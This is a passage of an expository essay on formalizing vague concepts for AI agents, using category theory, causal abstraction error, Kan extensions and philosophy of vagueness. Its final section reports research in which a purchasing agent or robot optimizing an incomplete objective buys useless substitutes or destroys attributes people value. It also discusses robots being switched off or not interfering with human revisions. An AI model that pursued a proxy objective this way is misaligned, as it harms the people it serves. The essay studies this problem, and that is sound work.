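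A larger complaint was that nobody had settled which transformations should count as arrows, though the examiner was sure that a sensible class existed. Until somebody finds it, category theory has little to work on. The examiner hoped that category theory would eventually yield theorems guaranteeing that a method of updating models is safe, or showing that no method of a certain kind can be safe.

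Armstrong had expressed similar doubts. He says he is "not fully sold on category theory as a mathematical tool", although fitting his ideas into it made him think harder about them. In *“Generalised” models*, a set of slides on the Topos Institute's website, he assesses the format against his own requirements. He rates it well on universality and changes of environment, but writes that features are not well integrated, that improvements to $Q$ are not integrated, and that transitions between models are therefore not so easy to understand.

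Both faults appear in the help-line example. The inequalities involve environments and probabilities but not features, so relabelling "emulated human" as "fax machine" would leave every row of the table unchanged. If a modeller keeps the same environments and links each one only to itself, the inequalities force $Q_0 = Q_1$, so no such arrow can represent a change in which the agent only corrects its estimate of how many callers are human. The slides describe most model changes as a refinement followed by an improvement to $Q$, so the category leaves out the second step of most changes.

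### Imperfect morphisms

In *Generalised models*, a post on imperfect morphisms, Armstrong tries to repair this. He notes that Newtonian mechanics and relativity agree approximately at low energies, but relativity is more accurate where they diverge, so they are not both correct descriptions of one underlying reality. He lists six conditions that a relation between models might satisfy. The weakest accepts any relation. An intermediate one, *Q-birelational*, requires everything with positive probability in either model to be linked to something with positive probability in the other. The two inequalities are fifth on the list. Each condition is preserved under composition, so each defines a category, and a modeller has to choose among them.

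Learning a fact can violate the first inequality. If the agent finds out that the caller is human, the new model drops $n$, which had probability 0.1 and is now linked to nothing, so the inequality would require $0.1 \le 0$. Armstrong handles such updates by putting conditions on the reversed relation instead. Updates then form their own category, but it is odd that something as ordinary as learning a fact needs separate treatment.

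His measure of imperfection is more useful. Given a relation $r$, look for adjusted distributions $Q_0'$ and $Q_1'$ that would satisfy the two inequalities exactly, and choose the pair that requires the least adjustment:

$$L(r) = \min\Big(\sum_{w}|Q_0(w)-Q_0'(w)| + \sum_{v}|Q_1(v)-Q_1'(v)|\Big).$$

This *length* is 0 exactly when $r$ already satisfies the inequalities. For Q-birelational relations, the length of a composite is at most the sum of the lengths. With the old recordings, linking emulated callers to "human" has length 0.04, to "not human" 0.10, to both 0, and to neither 0.14. If no emulated human has ever called and the other frequencies stay at 0.9 and 0.1, all four lengths are 0.

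*Underlying model of an imperfect morphism* (Armstrong, 2021) extends the earlier theorem to these relations. For any number $\alpha$ from 0 to 1, there is an underlying model that differs from the old model by $\alpha L(r)$ and from the new one by $(1-\alpha)L(r)$. Setting $\alpha$ to 0 treats the old model as correct and attributes the whole discrepancy to the new one. The theorem holds for every $\alpha$, so a modeller needs other evidence to decide which model is wrong.

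### Errors that add up

Armstrong's length compares how often things happen. An agent also has to predict the effects of its interventions, and two models can give the same frequencies but different predictions about those effects. Rischel and Weichwald (2021) built a category for this purpose in *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models*. Each object is a finite *causal model*, which consists of variables with finitely many values, arrows showing which variables directly influence which, and a rule for each variable that gives the probability of its values given the variables that influence it. To model an intervention such as "set the thermostat to 20", one fixes that variable and lets the rules determine the others.

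A transformation from a detailed model $M$ to a simpler model $M'$ has three parts:

1. It assigns every detailed variable to a simple one.
2. A *measurement function* calculates the value of each simple variable from the detailed variables assigned to it.
3. An *intervention kernel* gives, for each simple intervention, a probability distribution over detailed ways of carrying it out.

Their example of why the kernel matters is total cholesterol, which combines two kinds of lipoprotein, LDL and HDL. "Raise total cholesterol" is ambiguous because different diets raise the two by different amounts. If doctors prescribe only diets with similar effects on LDL and HDL, the simple model can be fairly accurate. If they might prescribe any diet, its error is larger. This is splintering in reverse, with two features merged into one, and the size of the error depends on how people use the merged concept.

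To calculate the error, one predicts the result of a simple intervention in two ways. One can use $M'$ directly, or translate the intervention into detailed terms, run $M$ and measure the result in simple terms. Each route gives a probability distribution. Rischel and Weichwald compare the two distributions, $p$ and $q$, by the *Jensen–Shannon distance*

$$d(p,q)=\sqrt{\tfrac12\sum_x p(x)\ln\frac{p(x)}{m(x)}+\tfrac12\sum_x q(x)\ln\frac{q(x)}{m(x)}}\,,\qquad m=\frac{p+q}{2}.$$

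The distance is 0 when the distributions are the same. With the natural logarithms used here, its maximum is $\sqrt{\ln 2}\approx 0.83$, reached when the distributions have no possible outcomes in common. The error of a transformation is the largest such distance over all interventions in the simple model. In categorical terms, it measures how far a square is from commuting in the worst case.

The main theorem says that if $f$ takes $M$ to $M'$ and $g$ takes $M'$ to $M''$, then

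$$\text{error}(g\circ f)\le \text{error}(f)+\text{error}(g).$$

The proof relies on the fact that the distance obeys the triangle inequality and never increases when two distributions go through the same further step.

Suppose an agent drives a forklift through a warehouse aisle. The floor is wet 10% of the time, and a worker is in the aisle 20% of the time, independently. In the detailed model $M$, if a worker is present, driving through injures them with probability 0.5 on a wet floor and 0.1 on a dry one. A developer simplifies $M$ to $M'$ by removing the influence of the floor and using the average injury probability, $0.1\times0.5+0.9\times0.1=0.14$, whenever a worker is present. The developer then simplifies $M'$ to $M''$ by removing the influence of the worker's presence as well, which makes the injury probability $0.2\times0.14=0.028$ in all circumstances.

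The worst case for every comparison is to set the floor to wet and put a worker in the aisle.

| Comparison | Predicted chance of injury in the worst case | Error |
|---|---|---|
| $M$ to $M'$ | 50% against 14% | 0.28 |
| $M'$ to $M''$ | 14% against 2.8% | 0.15 |
| $M$ to $M''$ | 50% against 2.8% | 0.41 |

The two steps add up to 0.43, slightly more than the true error of 0.41, as the theorem requires.

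Not every measure of error behaves like this. Rischel and Weichwald simplify a model of two air conditioners in much the same way. Their errors are 0.20 and 0.22 for the two steps and 0.37 for both together. But with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common way to compare distributions, the errors are 0.22 and 0.39 for the steps and 1.52 for both together. Rischel and Weichwald also prove that this gap can be arbitrarily large. A developer who used this measure could therefore approve a series of tiny simplifications and end up with a model very unlike the original.

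### When the bound stops helping

No error can exceed 0.83, so a bound above that figure rules nothing out. A developer who makes 100 simplifications with an error of 0.01 each gets a bound of 1, so the result could be anywhere from perfect to completely wrong. The theorem, like the composition law for degrees of similarity in an enriched category, gives much tighter bounds for short chains than for long ones.

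A bound well below the maximum can also be too weak to be useful. In the forklift example, an error of 0.41 is about half the maximum, yet $M''$ makes driving at a worker on a wet floor look nearly safe. Rare disasters also have little effect on the distance. If one model gives an injury a one-in-a-thousand chance and another rules it out, the distance between them is about 0.02.

The distance also ignores how different outcomes are from one another. Predicting a delay where the detailed model predicts an injury counts as much as predicting one harmless outcome in place of another. Rischel and Weichwald chose this deliberately. They argue that one has to know what the model is for to say how far apart two outcomes are, and that in that case one can directly test the actions the model recommends. I think this reasoning suits a scientist who will use a model for many purposes better than it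 suits the designer of an agent, who knows from the start that injuries matter more than delays. Rischel and Weichwald do mention that a measure based on distances between outcomes would also add up properly, as long as no step in the chain stretches those distances.

All of these errors are measured against a detailed model, which may itself be wrong. Rischel and Weichwald describe a game that would measure a model's error against reality. One player chooses an intervention and tosses a coin to decide whether to carry it out in the real world or draw a result from the model. The other player sees the result and states a probability that it is real. The better the second player can distinguish real results from the model's, the larger the model's error. If $M$ has a small error by this measure and the step from $M$ to $M'$ adds only a small error, then $M'$ will also have a small error, so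 the experiments don't have to be repeated for $M'$.

Playing the game with the variable "a human was injured" requires someone to look at the real world and record a yes or a no. Two teams who disagree about whether emulated humans count as human could therefore measure different errors for the same model. The measurement function must also give exactly one answer for each input, even if that answer is a degree. Mistakes about what will happen to humans are much easier to accommodate in the theory than disagreement about who is human.

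### Abstraction as a natural transformation

The forum commenter who suggested that abstraction might be a natural transformation got a request for a detailed example. Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, work the idea out for causal models. They separate a model's parts from its *queries*, the questions that people use it to answer, such as "How likely is the forklift to brake if we put a worker in the aisle?" Let $Q_L$ and $Q_H$ be a matching pair of queries in a low-level and a high-level model. The low-level model might be a neural network that drives the forklift, and the high-level model a short causal diagram that a human can read. Let $\tau_X$ translate low-level inputs into high-level ones, and let $\tau_Y$ do the same for outputs. The high-level model is an abstraction of the low-level one if

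$$\tau_Y\circ Q_L = Q_H\circ\tau_X$$

for every matching pair. Running the network and then translating its output must give the same probabilities as translating the input and then using the diagram. This is the equation for a natural transformation, with queries in place of arrows.

Lorenz and Tull show that many existing definitions of causal abstraction are special cases of this equation and fall into two kinds. A *downward* abstraction sends each high-level query to a low-level one. It suits general questions such as "What happens if we intervene on the worker's position?" An *upward* abstraction goes from low-level queries to high-level ones. It suits specific interventions, because there are usually many changes to a network's internal activity that amount to "put a worker in the aisle".

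Lorenz and Tull also define a stricter requirement, *mechanism-level* abstraction, under which each mechanism in the diagram, such as the one by which a worker's presence causes braking, must correspond to its own arrangement of low-level parts. Without this requirement, a network could answer every query correctly while working quite differently inside from the way the diagram suggests. Lorenz and Tull prove which groupings of low-level variables allow mechanism-level abstraction, but leave open how often typical abstractions achieve it.

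The equation provides a definite test of whether an agent's network contains the concept *human*. One proposes a translation $\tau$, intervenes on the network and checks whether its behaviour matches the diagram. Shani and colleagues looked at distances between embeddings. This test goes well beyond that because it examines what the network does with the concept. But it compares the network with a diagram that somebody has already drawn. In the causal case, $\tau$ must also be deterministic, so each pattern of activity translates into exactly one value of "worker present". Because the condition is an equation, a network that matches the diagram 99% of the time fails the test. Lorenz and Tull refer to Rischel and Weichwald for how errors combine.

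Erik Jenner's proposal in *Abstractions as morphisms between (co)algebras* is less tied to causal models. In his commuting square, a functor specifies what the summary has to support. Depending on the functor, the summary may need enough information to predict the next state of the world, list the possible next states, give their probabilities, or add two numbers. For image classification, it must keep whatever is needed to predict the correct label.

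Jenner lists several objections of his own. All his examples use ordinary sets and functions, so the category theory may be unnecessary. His account of a good abstraction for an agent that can act also leaves out the agent's goals. A commenter agreed that commuting diagrams are worth keeping in mind but doubted that they lead to anything actionable.

The doubt is too strong for causal models, where a developer can use Rischel and Weichwald's theorem to avoid repeating experiments after each simplification. It is more convincing for the concept *human*. In Jenner's image example, the label is itself a function from images to answers, and a modeller can use the square to see which details of a picture the summary can drop without changing the answer. If the picture shows an emulated person talking on a screen, somebody has to choose the correct label before drawing the square.

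## Extending a concept to new cases: Kan extensions and sharpenings

People usually label a new case by comparing it with cases they have already settled. A furniture dealer who has called one seat a chair and decided that another is not will compare the next seat with both, much as a judge compares a dispute with earlier rulings. Category theory's general tool for extending such judgments is the *Kan extension*, which takes a functor on a small category of settled cases and gives the best approximation, from one side, to an extension of that functor to a larger category.

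### Extending a ranking

Suppose the dealer scores seats from 0 to 5 on both back support and stability, and ranks one seat at least as high as another if it scores at least as well on both. A ranking is a category with a single arrow from $x$ to $y$ whenever $x \le y$. The answers also form a category, with an arrow from "no" to "yes". A functor from seats to answers is then an *order-preserving* map, so anything that ranks at least as high as a chair is also a chair.

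When the arrows stood for resemblance, every object in the carpenter's series had to get the same answer, because resemblance runs in both directions. These arrows run only one way, so a functor can map the first 61 objects to "yes" and the rest to "no". This preserves the ranking, but the 61st and 62nd objects get different answers even though they are neighbours.

Let $K$ be the verdicts on the settled cases, and let $G$ place those cases among all the seats. The left Kan extension of $K$ along $G$ is a functor $L$ with a natural transformation from $K$ to $L \circ G$, such that any other functor with such a transformation receives a unique compatible transformation from $L$. The right Kan extension $R$ reverses the directions. Between order-preserving maps, a natural transformation is just an inequality that holds everywhere. So $L$ is the smallest order-preserving map that is at least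 $K$ on the settled cases, and $R$ is the largest that is at most $K$ there. Shiebler (2022), in *Kan Extensions in Data Science and Machine Learning*, derives the formulas for yes-or-no answers:

$$\begin{aligned}
L(x) = \text{yes} &\iff \text{some settled } x' \le x \text{ has } K(x') = \text{yes},\\
R(x) = \text{no} &\iff \text{some settled } x' \ge x \text{ has } K(x') = \text{no}.
\end{aligned}$$

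If the verdicts are consistent with the ranking, both extensions reproduce them, and any other order-preserving map that reproduces them lies between $L$ and $R$. Of these maps, $L$ applies the concept most narrowly and $R$ most broadly.

Suppose the dealer has judged that a seat scoring $(3,3)$ is a chair and that one scoring $(1,1)$ is not.

| New seat (back support, stability) | Cautious extension $L$ | Generous extension $R$ | Result |
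|---|---|---|---|
| $(4,3)$ | yes | yes | a chair |
| $(0,1)$ | no | no | not a chair |
| $(2,2)$ | no | yes | undecided |
| $(5,0)$ | no | yes | undecided |

Two precedents settle 13 of the 36 possible pairs of scores and leave 23 open. The table gives $(2,2)$ and $(5,0)$ the same result, but they are open for different reasons. The pair $(2,2)$ lies between the precedents, and a few more rulings in that region would settle it. The pair $(5,0)$, which might describe a high-backed seat that tips over easily, ranks neither above nor below either precedent, so no ruling on a seat between $(1,1)$ and $(3,3)$ can settle it.

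The results depend mostly on the ranking, which can be wrong. A church pew might score $(4,4)$, yet many people would not call it a chair. If that verdict is added to the earlier ones, no order-preserving map fits them all. The formulas still give answers if one treats the settled cases as unranked among themselves, but $L$ now accepts the pew because it outranks a chair, and $R$ rejects the $(3,3)$ chair because the pew outranks it. When verdicts conflict, the left extension can therefore accept cases that the right extension rejects, which reverses their usual order.

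Kan extensions also exist for degrees of membership. The lower limits on membership in an enriched category, such as 0.37 for the board under multiplication, are left Kan extensions of a single verdict about the dining chair. Under the Łukasiewicz rule, if similarity falls by 0.01 at each step, the left and right Kan extensions coincide, so only one concept gives the dining chair 1 and the board 0. If similarity falls by 0.02 instead, the object halfway along can have any degree from 0 to 1.

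### Shirts and T-shirts

Shiebler tested the yes-or-no version on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing, where the task was to tell shirts from T-shirts. Nobody had ranked the pictures by how shirt-like they were, so a computer had to learn a ranking. A linear model $f$ turned the 784 pixels of each picture into 10 scores, and training adjusted the model to reduce the *ordering loss*

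$$\ell(f) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} \max\Big(0,\ \max_{\text{T-shirts}} f_i(x) - \min_{\text{shirts}} f_i(x)\Big).$$

For each score, this is the highest T-shirt score minus the lowest shirt score. Shiebler repeated the experiment ten times, each time with 9,000 training and 1,000 test pictures, and averaged the results.

| Classifier | Pictures | Shirts it got right | T-shirts it got right |
|---|---|---|---|
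| Left Kan extension | training | 100% | 61.2% |
| Right Kan extension | training | 70.5% | 100% |
| Left Kan extension | test | 81.5% | 59.3% |
| Right Kan extension | test | 69.1% | 83.7% |

The two figures of 100% follow from the definitions, since the left extension cannot reject a case already settled as yes and the right extension cannot accept one already settled as no. These guarantees do not apply to new pictures. The right extension is stricter here because the labels conflict, but it still classified about one in six new T-shirts as shirts.

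On the training pictures, the classifiers disagreed about 29.5% of shirts and 38.8% of T-shirts. The experiment measured only agreement with the given labels, so it does not show whether people hesitate over the same garments. A picture may be hard to classify because the garment is borderline or because a linear model cannot detect the collar.

Shiebler describes the ordering loss as an approximation to the size of the region where the extensions disagree. The loss measures conflict among the labels but not the gaps between them. For the dealer's first two seats, the loss is 0 because the chair beats the other seat on both scores, yet 23 pairs of scores remain undecided. Training on this loss can therefore produce a ranking that fits every past verdict but leaves most future ones undecided.

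A second application, to grouping, leads to the sorites paradox. Suppose someone has decided, for pairs of things only, that two things belong together when they are at most a distance $\delta$ apart. To extend this to larger collections, Shiebler gives every unjudged collection a default grouping, then takes Kan extensions. Adding things to a collection can merge groups but cannot split them. The left extension therefore puts two things together whenever a chain of steps no longer than $\delta$ connects them, even if the two are more than $\delta$ apart.

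If $\delta$ is one step of the carpenter's series, the dining chair and the board end up in the same group. The right extension also puts everything in one group, because no judged collection is large enough to limit it. The two extensions give the same wrong grouping. The original rule separated the chair from the board when applied to them as a pair, but that separation does not constrain the grouping once the objects in between are included.

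### How much "learning is a Kan extension" means

Mac Lane popularized the slogan "all concepts are Kan extensions". He was referring partly to the basic constructions of category theory, many of which can be defined as Kan extensions, and not to everyday concepts such as "chair". *Learning Is a Kan Extension* (Pugh, Grundy and colleagues, 2025) proves a nearly as general result about machine learning. It starts with a set of models, a function $\mathrm{Inf}$ that gives the data each model would produce, and a target $d$. Learning means finding the model $m$ with the smallest error $\mathrm{Err}(d, \mathrm{Inf}(m))$. The main theorem is that every problem of this form can be presented so that its best solutions are exactly the left Kan extensions of $d$.

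The proof assumes a function $\mathrm{Alg}$ that already picks a best model for every target that has one. It then builds a category in which the only arrow out of $d$, apart from the identity, goes to $\mathrm{Inf}(\mathrm{Alg}(d))$, the data produced by the chosen model. The Kan extension has to follow that arrow, so it gives the model that $\mathrm{Alg}$ picked. Pugh and colleagues say that they construct the arrows to select a minimiser artificially. The theorem shows that Kan extensions are flexible enough to describe learning, but it doesn't help find a good model or decide which errors matter.

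A lesser theorem in the same work is more useful. If the arrows come from elsewhere and a left Kan extension exists, that extension minimises every measure of error that respects the arrows. A developer then has to choose the arrows instead of an error measure. Pugh and colleagues accept that extending data beyond itself always requires an added assumption, such as linearity or smoothness. For the seats, that assumption was the ranking.

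### A seat with no place in the ranking

Wittgenstein's chair that vanishes and comes back is a harder case than $(5,0)$. While present, it might score $(4,4)$ and would then count as a chair under both extensions, but only because neither score measures whether a seat disappears. Once the dealer notices the problem, the ranking needs a new dimension, and there are several ways to add one.

| What the dealer adds | $L$ | $R$ | Result |
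|---|---|---|---|
| A third score for being there whenever someone sits down, which this chair passes | yes | yes | a chair |
| A third score for never vanishing, compared separately from the other two | no | yes | undecided |
| A rule that anything that vanishes ranks below everything that does not | no | no | not a chair |

All three rankings agree with the old one on every seat that has never vanished, so no past verdict favours one of them. The definition of a Kan extension does not help choose between them either, because it takes the larger category as given and selects only the best functor on it. This is open texture in formal terms. Nobody making the earlier verdicts had to consider whether a seat stays put, and each row of the table is a different way of taking that into account.

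### Complete sharpenings

Philosophers of vagueness also extend concepts beyond their settled cases, usually with *sharpenings*, which make a vague concept more precise without overturning its clear cases. In *supervaluationism*, which Kit Fine worked out in the 1970s, a sentence is true if it is true on every admissible sharpening that settles all cases, false if it is false on all such sharpenings, and otherwise neither.

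For the dealer's seats, we can take the complete sharpenings to be all the order-preserving maps that fit the two precedents. $L$ and $R$ are the lowest and highest of these maps. So "this seat is a chair" is true on every sharpening exactly when $L$ maps the seat to yes, and false on every sharpening exactly when $R$ maps it to no. Supervaluationism and the pair of Kan extensions therefore agree about single seats.

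The full set of sharpenings contains more information than its two extremes. Seats scoring $(2,1)$ and $(2,2)$ are both undecided, but "if the first is a chair, so is the second" is true on every sharpening. Fine called such links *penumbral connections*. Recording each seat only as "undecided" loses these connections.

Supervaluationism also has an answer to the sorites. Suppose everyone accepts the carpenter's objects $x_0$ to $x_{40}$ as chairs and rejects $x_{71}$ to $x_{100}$. The last chair can then be any object from $x_{40}$ to $x_{70}$, which gives 31 complete sharpenings. Each of them has a last chair, so "some object in the series is the last chair" is true. But "this is the last chair" is not true of any particular object, and critics find it hard to accept a true existence claim without a true instance. Supervaluationists can reply that the sentence means only that there is a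 last chair however the line is drawn. They have more trouble with higher-order vagueness, because the boundaries at 40 and 71 are sharp too.

### Verdicts that speakers can take back

All 31 sharpenings also violate tolerance, because any sharp classification of the series that separates the dining chair from the board must do so. Shapiro avoids this by using sharpenings that leave some cases open.

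The central claim of Shapiro's *Vagueness in Context* (2006), according to the UConn Philosophy Department's summary, is that in some borderline cases competent speakers can either apply a word or withhold it without misusing it or getting the facts wrong. Shapiro calls this freedom "open texture", borrowing Waismann's term, but applies it to ordinary borderline cases as well as unforeseen ones. Much like supervaluationism, the formal theory begins with a base interpretation and its sharpenings, but it does not give truth on all sharpenings a central role.

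In this theory, when a competent speaker judges a borderline object to be a chair, it is a chair in that conversation. Tolerance prevents the speaker from judging a nearly identical object not to be a chair in the same context. But the speaker may leave the second object undecided, so tolerance does not force a chain of judgments from one object to the next.

One can write the resulting concept as a functor. Let $P$ be a set of stages, each with the verdicts in force at that point, and let $p \le q$ mean that stage $q$ keeps everything decided at $p$ and may add more. The concept sends each stage to a pair of sets,

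$$C(p) = (Y_p, N_p), \qquad p \le q \ \Rightarrow\ Y_p \subseteq Y_q \text{ and } N_p \subseteq N_q,$$

where $Y_p$ contains the cases judged to fall under the concept and $N_p$ those judged not to. A case may be in neither set, but not in both. The word "chair" then has a family of extensions that grow as people settle more cases, and no single member of the family is the correct one.

Conversations do not always move upwards through $P$. Suppose the dealer goes down the series one object at a time, accepts everything up to and including $x_{55}$, and then rejects $x_{56}$. By tolerance, $x_{55}$ can no longer count as a chair in this context, so the verdict on it lapses. The new stage has gained a rejection and lost an acceptance, so neither stage is above the other. The functor describes how verdicts can accumulate, but a speaker who judges a long series of borderline cases will also have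 to withdraw some.

Gross (2009), in his review *Stewart Shapiro, Vagueness in Context*, objects that tolerance conflicts with the freedom to go either way on borderline cases. In the carpenter's series, $x_{40}$ is a clear chair in every context, so under tolerance nobody can reject $x_{41}$, even though it is supposed to be borderline and so open to rejection. By the same reasoning, nobody can accept $x_{70}$. The conflict affects only these two objects at the edges of the borderline region. Speakers can still go either way on the other 28 undecided objects, but Shapiro's claim was about every borderline case.

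One could reply that tolerance doesn't always apply. Someone who has to sort coloured balls into two bins may make ball 134 the last red one, though ball 135 looks nearly the same. Gross answers that the need to sort may change the standard of comparison from red in general to "at least as red as ball 134". The context would then be different, so the verdict would not count against tolerance in the original one. Another reply is to restrict the freedom to cases that differ noticeably from every clear one. This seems a reasonable concession, and Gross thinks it keeps the character of the account. But it does not repair Shapiro's definition of a determinate case as a true one that nobody could competently deny. If a speaker accepts $x_{41}$, that case meets the definition and stops being borderline.

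### The order in which cases turn up

If speakers can classify a new case either way, their choice may depend on an accident. In 1982 the philosopher Mark Wilson imagined islanders who have never seen an aeroplane. If they first see one in flight, they call it a bird, but if they first find one on the ground, they call it a house. Either way, they feel they are using the word as they always have.

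Jackman (1999), in *We Live Forwards but Understand Backwards*, adapts the story. On his island every flying thing is a bird, and the islanders call them "aves". They believe that only aves can fly and that all aves are alive. An islander named Edwin sees a plane in the sky and naturally calls it an ave. When it lands and he finds it isn't alive, he concludes that not all aves are living things. Had he first seen the plane on the ground, he would have said it was not an ave, and after watching it take off he would have concluded that some things other than aves can fly.

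The plane is in a similar position to the seat that scores $(2,2)$. Suppose the two scores are for flying and for being alive. Birds score $(1,1)$ and count as aves, and stones score $(0,0)$ and do not. A plane scores $(1,0)$, which lies between these two precedents, and neither settles whether it counts. Both versions of Edwin end up knowing the same facts about planes but reach opposite verdicts.

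$$\begin{aligned}
\text{first seen in the air, then on the ground} &\longrightarrow \text{an ave}\\
\text{first seen on the ground, then in the air} &\longrightarrow \text{not an ave}
\end{aligned}$$

These two routes cannot lead to the same stage under any functor of the kind defined above, because that stage would have to keep both verdicts and so put the plane in both $Y$ and $N$. The modeller therefore has to index the concept by histories, including the order of events, instead of by what people know. The two histories then branch, and they rejoin only if somebody retracts a verdict.

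Jackman also gives a real case from taxonomy. Around 1820, naturalists named a type of zebra in Kenya "Grant's zebra", and a few years later they named a different-looking type from present-day Zimbabwe "Chapman's zebra". Naturalists discovered only later that the two interbreed near the Zambezi and shade into each other. If they had explored the Zambezi first, Jackman argues, they would probably have applied "Grant's zebra" to the whole species. The sentence "Grant's zebra has striped feet" is true as the name is actually used, but it would be false if the name covered the whole species, since the zebras in Zimbabwe have no stripes on their feet.

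He concludes that later use helps determine what speakers meant all along. A claim is *settled* at a moment if it is true in every history that passes through that moment. This is the supervaluationist definition of truth with histories in place of sharpenings. If the future was open in 1820, it was not settled then what "Grant's zebra" covered, but looking back from today we can say that the term always meant the Kenyan type.

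Many people find it odd that the meaning of a remark made in 1820 could depend on an expedition in 1823. Jackman replies that the later event doesn't cause the earlier meaning, any more than Clinton's re-election in 1996 caused a 1995 prediction of it to be true. In *Temporal externalism, conceptual continuity, meaning, and use*, he says that either future use helps fix meaning or meaning does not rest on use alone, and he prefers the first option. Even if Jackman is right, Edwin cannot consult later usage when deciding what to call the first plane.

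The order of encounters should decide a new case only when the alternatives are nearly tied. Jackman requires an acceptable outcome to preserve enough of people's firmly held beliefs and applications, and to have no rival that preserves significantly more. If nearly everything the islanders believed about aves had concerned eggs and feathers, a plane in the air might have puzzled them for a while, but they probably would not have kept calling it an ave. Whether *human* covers emulated people could be such a near tie. Those who first knew one as a voice on the telephone, with memories and a sense of humour, might well extend the word to it, while those who first knew it as a file on a company's server might not.

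### Stages that nobody has listed

To define the functor $C$, someone must first write down an ordering of stages and a set of possible cases. The set does not include a vanishing chair until someone thinks of it, so a model built from listed stages seems to represent surprise only by leaving out the surprising cases.

One repair is to give each stage its own set of cases, with maps from earlier sets to later ones. New dimensions can then appear along with new objects. This is more realistic, but whoever writes down the functor still has to list what will appear at each stage.

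A better reply is that a theorist can prove statements about every ordering of stages that meets certain conditions without listing the stages, just as geometers prove theorems about every triangle without drawing each one. For example, if later stages keep all earlier verdicts, then no stage can lie above two stages that disagree, whatever the disagreement is about. Jackman's branching histories similarly represent 1820 as a moment with several possible futures, which nobody in 1820 needed to be able to describe.

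This reply works as an explanation of how a word can remain the same word through surprises. It is less useful to a programmer, who has to supply a specific set of cases and a specific ranking. A theorem about all orderings can provide conditions for the program to check, such as whether it has kept its earlier verdicts. The program can also stop and ask for help when a new seat has a feature that the ranking does not include. But someone or something must first record that feature, and a program that receives only scores for back support and stability cannot detect that a chair has vanished.

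## What happens when an agent optimizes a formalized concept

A formalization of "chair" can be wrong about a few odd objects and still describe a furniture shop well. These mistakes matter much more once an agent uses it to decide what to buy or build, because the agent looks for whatever scores best, which may be an odd object no human buyer would have considered.

### Chairs, crates and a budget of 100

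Suppose a purchasing agent has a budget of 100 and an instruction to buy chairs. Chairs cost 10 each and have degree 1. Wooden crates cost 1 each, and the modeller has given them degree 0.5 because people can sit on them. The agent can afford 10 chairs or 100 crates.

| Objective | Score of 10 chairs | Score of 100 crates | Purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count everything with degree 0.5 or more | 10 | 100 | crates |
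| Add up the degrees | 10 | 50 | crates |
| Add up the squares of the degrees | 10 | 25 | crates |
| Add up the fourth powers of the degrees | 10 | 6.25 | chairs |
| Count everything with degree 0.9 or more | 10 | 0 | chairs |

The degrees are the same in every row, and they are correctly lower for a crate than for a chair. Accurate degrees therefore don't protect the buyer unless the objective also uses them correctly. Raising the degrees to a power $k$ favours chairs only if $100 \times 0.5^k < 10$, which requires $k$ above about 3.3. Zadeh's "very" only squares the degree, so an agent looking for things that are very much chairs would still buy crates.

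The right exponent also depends on prices. If the agent finds a supplier who sells crates for 0.1 each, it can afford 1,000 of them, and $k$ must exceed about 6.6. The better the agent is at finding bargains, the larger $k$ has to be, and the designer does not know in advance what the agent will find.

A cutoff at 0.9 avoids this problem, because no discount raises a crate's degree. But the cutoff still fails if the formula that assigns the degrees leaves out something important. The log-concave "chair" in the section on fuzzy sets used only the heights of the seat and the backrest. A cardboard cutout with a 45-centimetre seat height and a 50-centimetre backrest gets degree 1, though it would collapse if anyone sat on it. At 2 each, the agent could buy 50 cutouts, which would beat the real chairs under every rule in the table.

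A quota would help against the crates. If the buyer has eight guests and no use for a ninth seat, eight chairs score 8 and eight crates score 4, so even the plain sum of degrees is higher for chairs. Many everyday instructions have an unstated quota like this.

If a degree of 0.5 is the probability that crates count as chairs, as Lewis and Lawry's account suggests, the sum of the degrees is the expected number of chairs. But the crates are all alike, so either all of them count as chairs or none do, and the buyer has an even chance of ending up with 100 chairs or with none. An agent that judged each purchase by the worst admissible reading of "chair" would count 10 chairs from buying the chairs and 0 from buying the crates, so it would buy the chairs.

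### Objectives that leave something out

The cardboard cutout wins because the formula leaves out strength. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) studied the general case of this omission in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a person values $L$ attributes of the world but gives a robot an objective that includes only some of them. Limited resources force trade-offs between the attributes.

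One of their examples is a service that recommends content, whose designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of these four attributes, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Suppose no attribute can fall below 0, revenue and quality start at 1 each, diversity and well-being start at 7 each, and the robot's objective is the sum of revenue and quality.

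| Stage | Revenue and quality | Diversity and well-being | Robot's objective | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 each | 7 each | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 each | 5 each | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 each | 0 each | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The robot does useful work at first, then undoes it and leaves the designers worse off than at the start.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives conditions under which the loss has no limit. The objective must be continuous and increase with every attribute it includes, and the robot must increase it as far as possible. At least one omitted attribute must be able to fall very low. For every level of utility $u$, the feasible states with utility of at least $u$ must also form a closed and bounded set, which roughly means that moving the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. Optimization then eventually takes utility below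 any given level. The last condition is also necessary for this guarantee. In the recommendation example, the damage stopped at 14.1 because no attribute could go below 0.

The theorem concerns attributes that the objective leaves out entirely. It fits the cardboard cutout or Wittgenstein's vanishing chair better than the crates, because the crates' degree of 0.5 already reflects their shortcomings. In an instruction about humans, the theorem therefore applies more to open texture than to ordinary borderline cases.

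Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. The first is to make the robot keep every attribute that its objective doesn't mention unchanged. Any gain on a suitable objective is then a real gain, but the robot must avoid changing things that nobody has listed.

The second is to let the person revise the objective as the work proceeds. Without further assumptions, the best guaranteed result comes from switching the robot off immediately, since it might ruin an unmentioned attribute for a tiny gain on a mentioned one. If the robot never wastes resources, the person can do better by naming the attributes that currently add the most utility per unit of resources. In the example, a unit of resources adds seven times as much utility when used on an attribute at 1 as on one at 7, so the person should name revenue and quality first, then stop the robot when all four attributes reach 5. This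 works only if the robot changes the world slowly enough for the person to keep up and doesn't interfere with the revisions.

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) had drawn a similar lesson from economics. The parties to a contract sometimes leave it incomplete on purpose and plan to renegotiate once they know more. For a word like "human", this would mean the agent brings an unexpected case to people and waits for them to decide, as communities do in Shapiro and Roberts's account.

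### How much a designer would have to say

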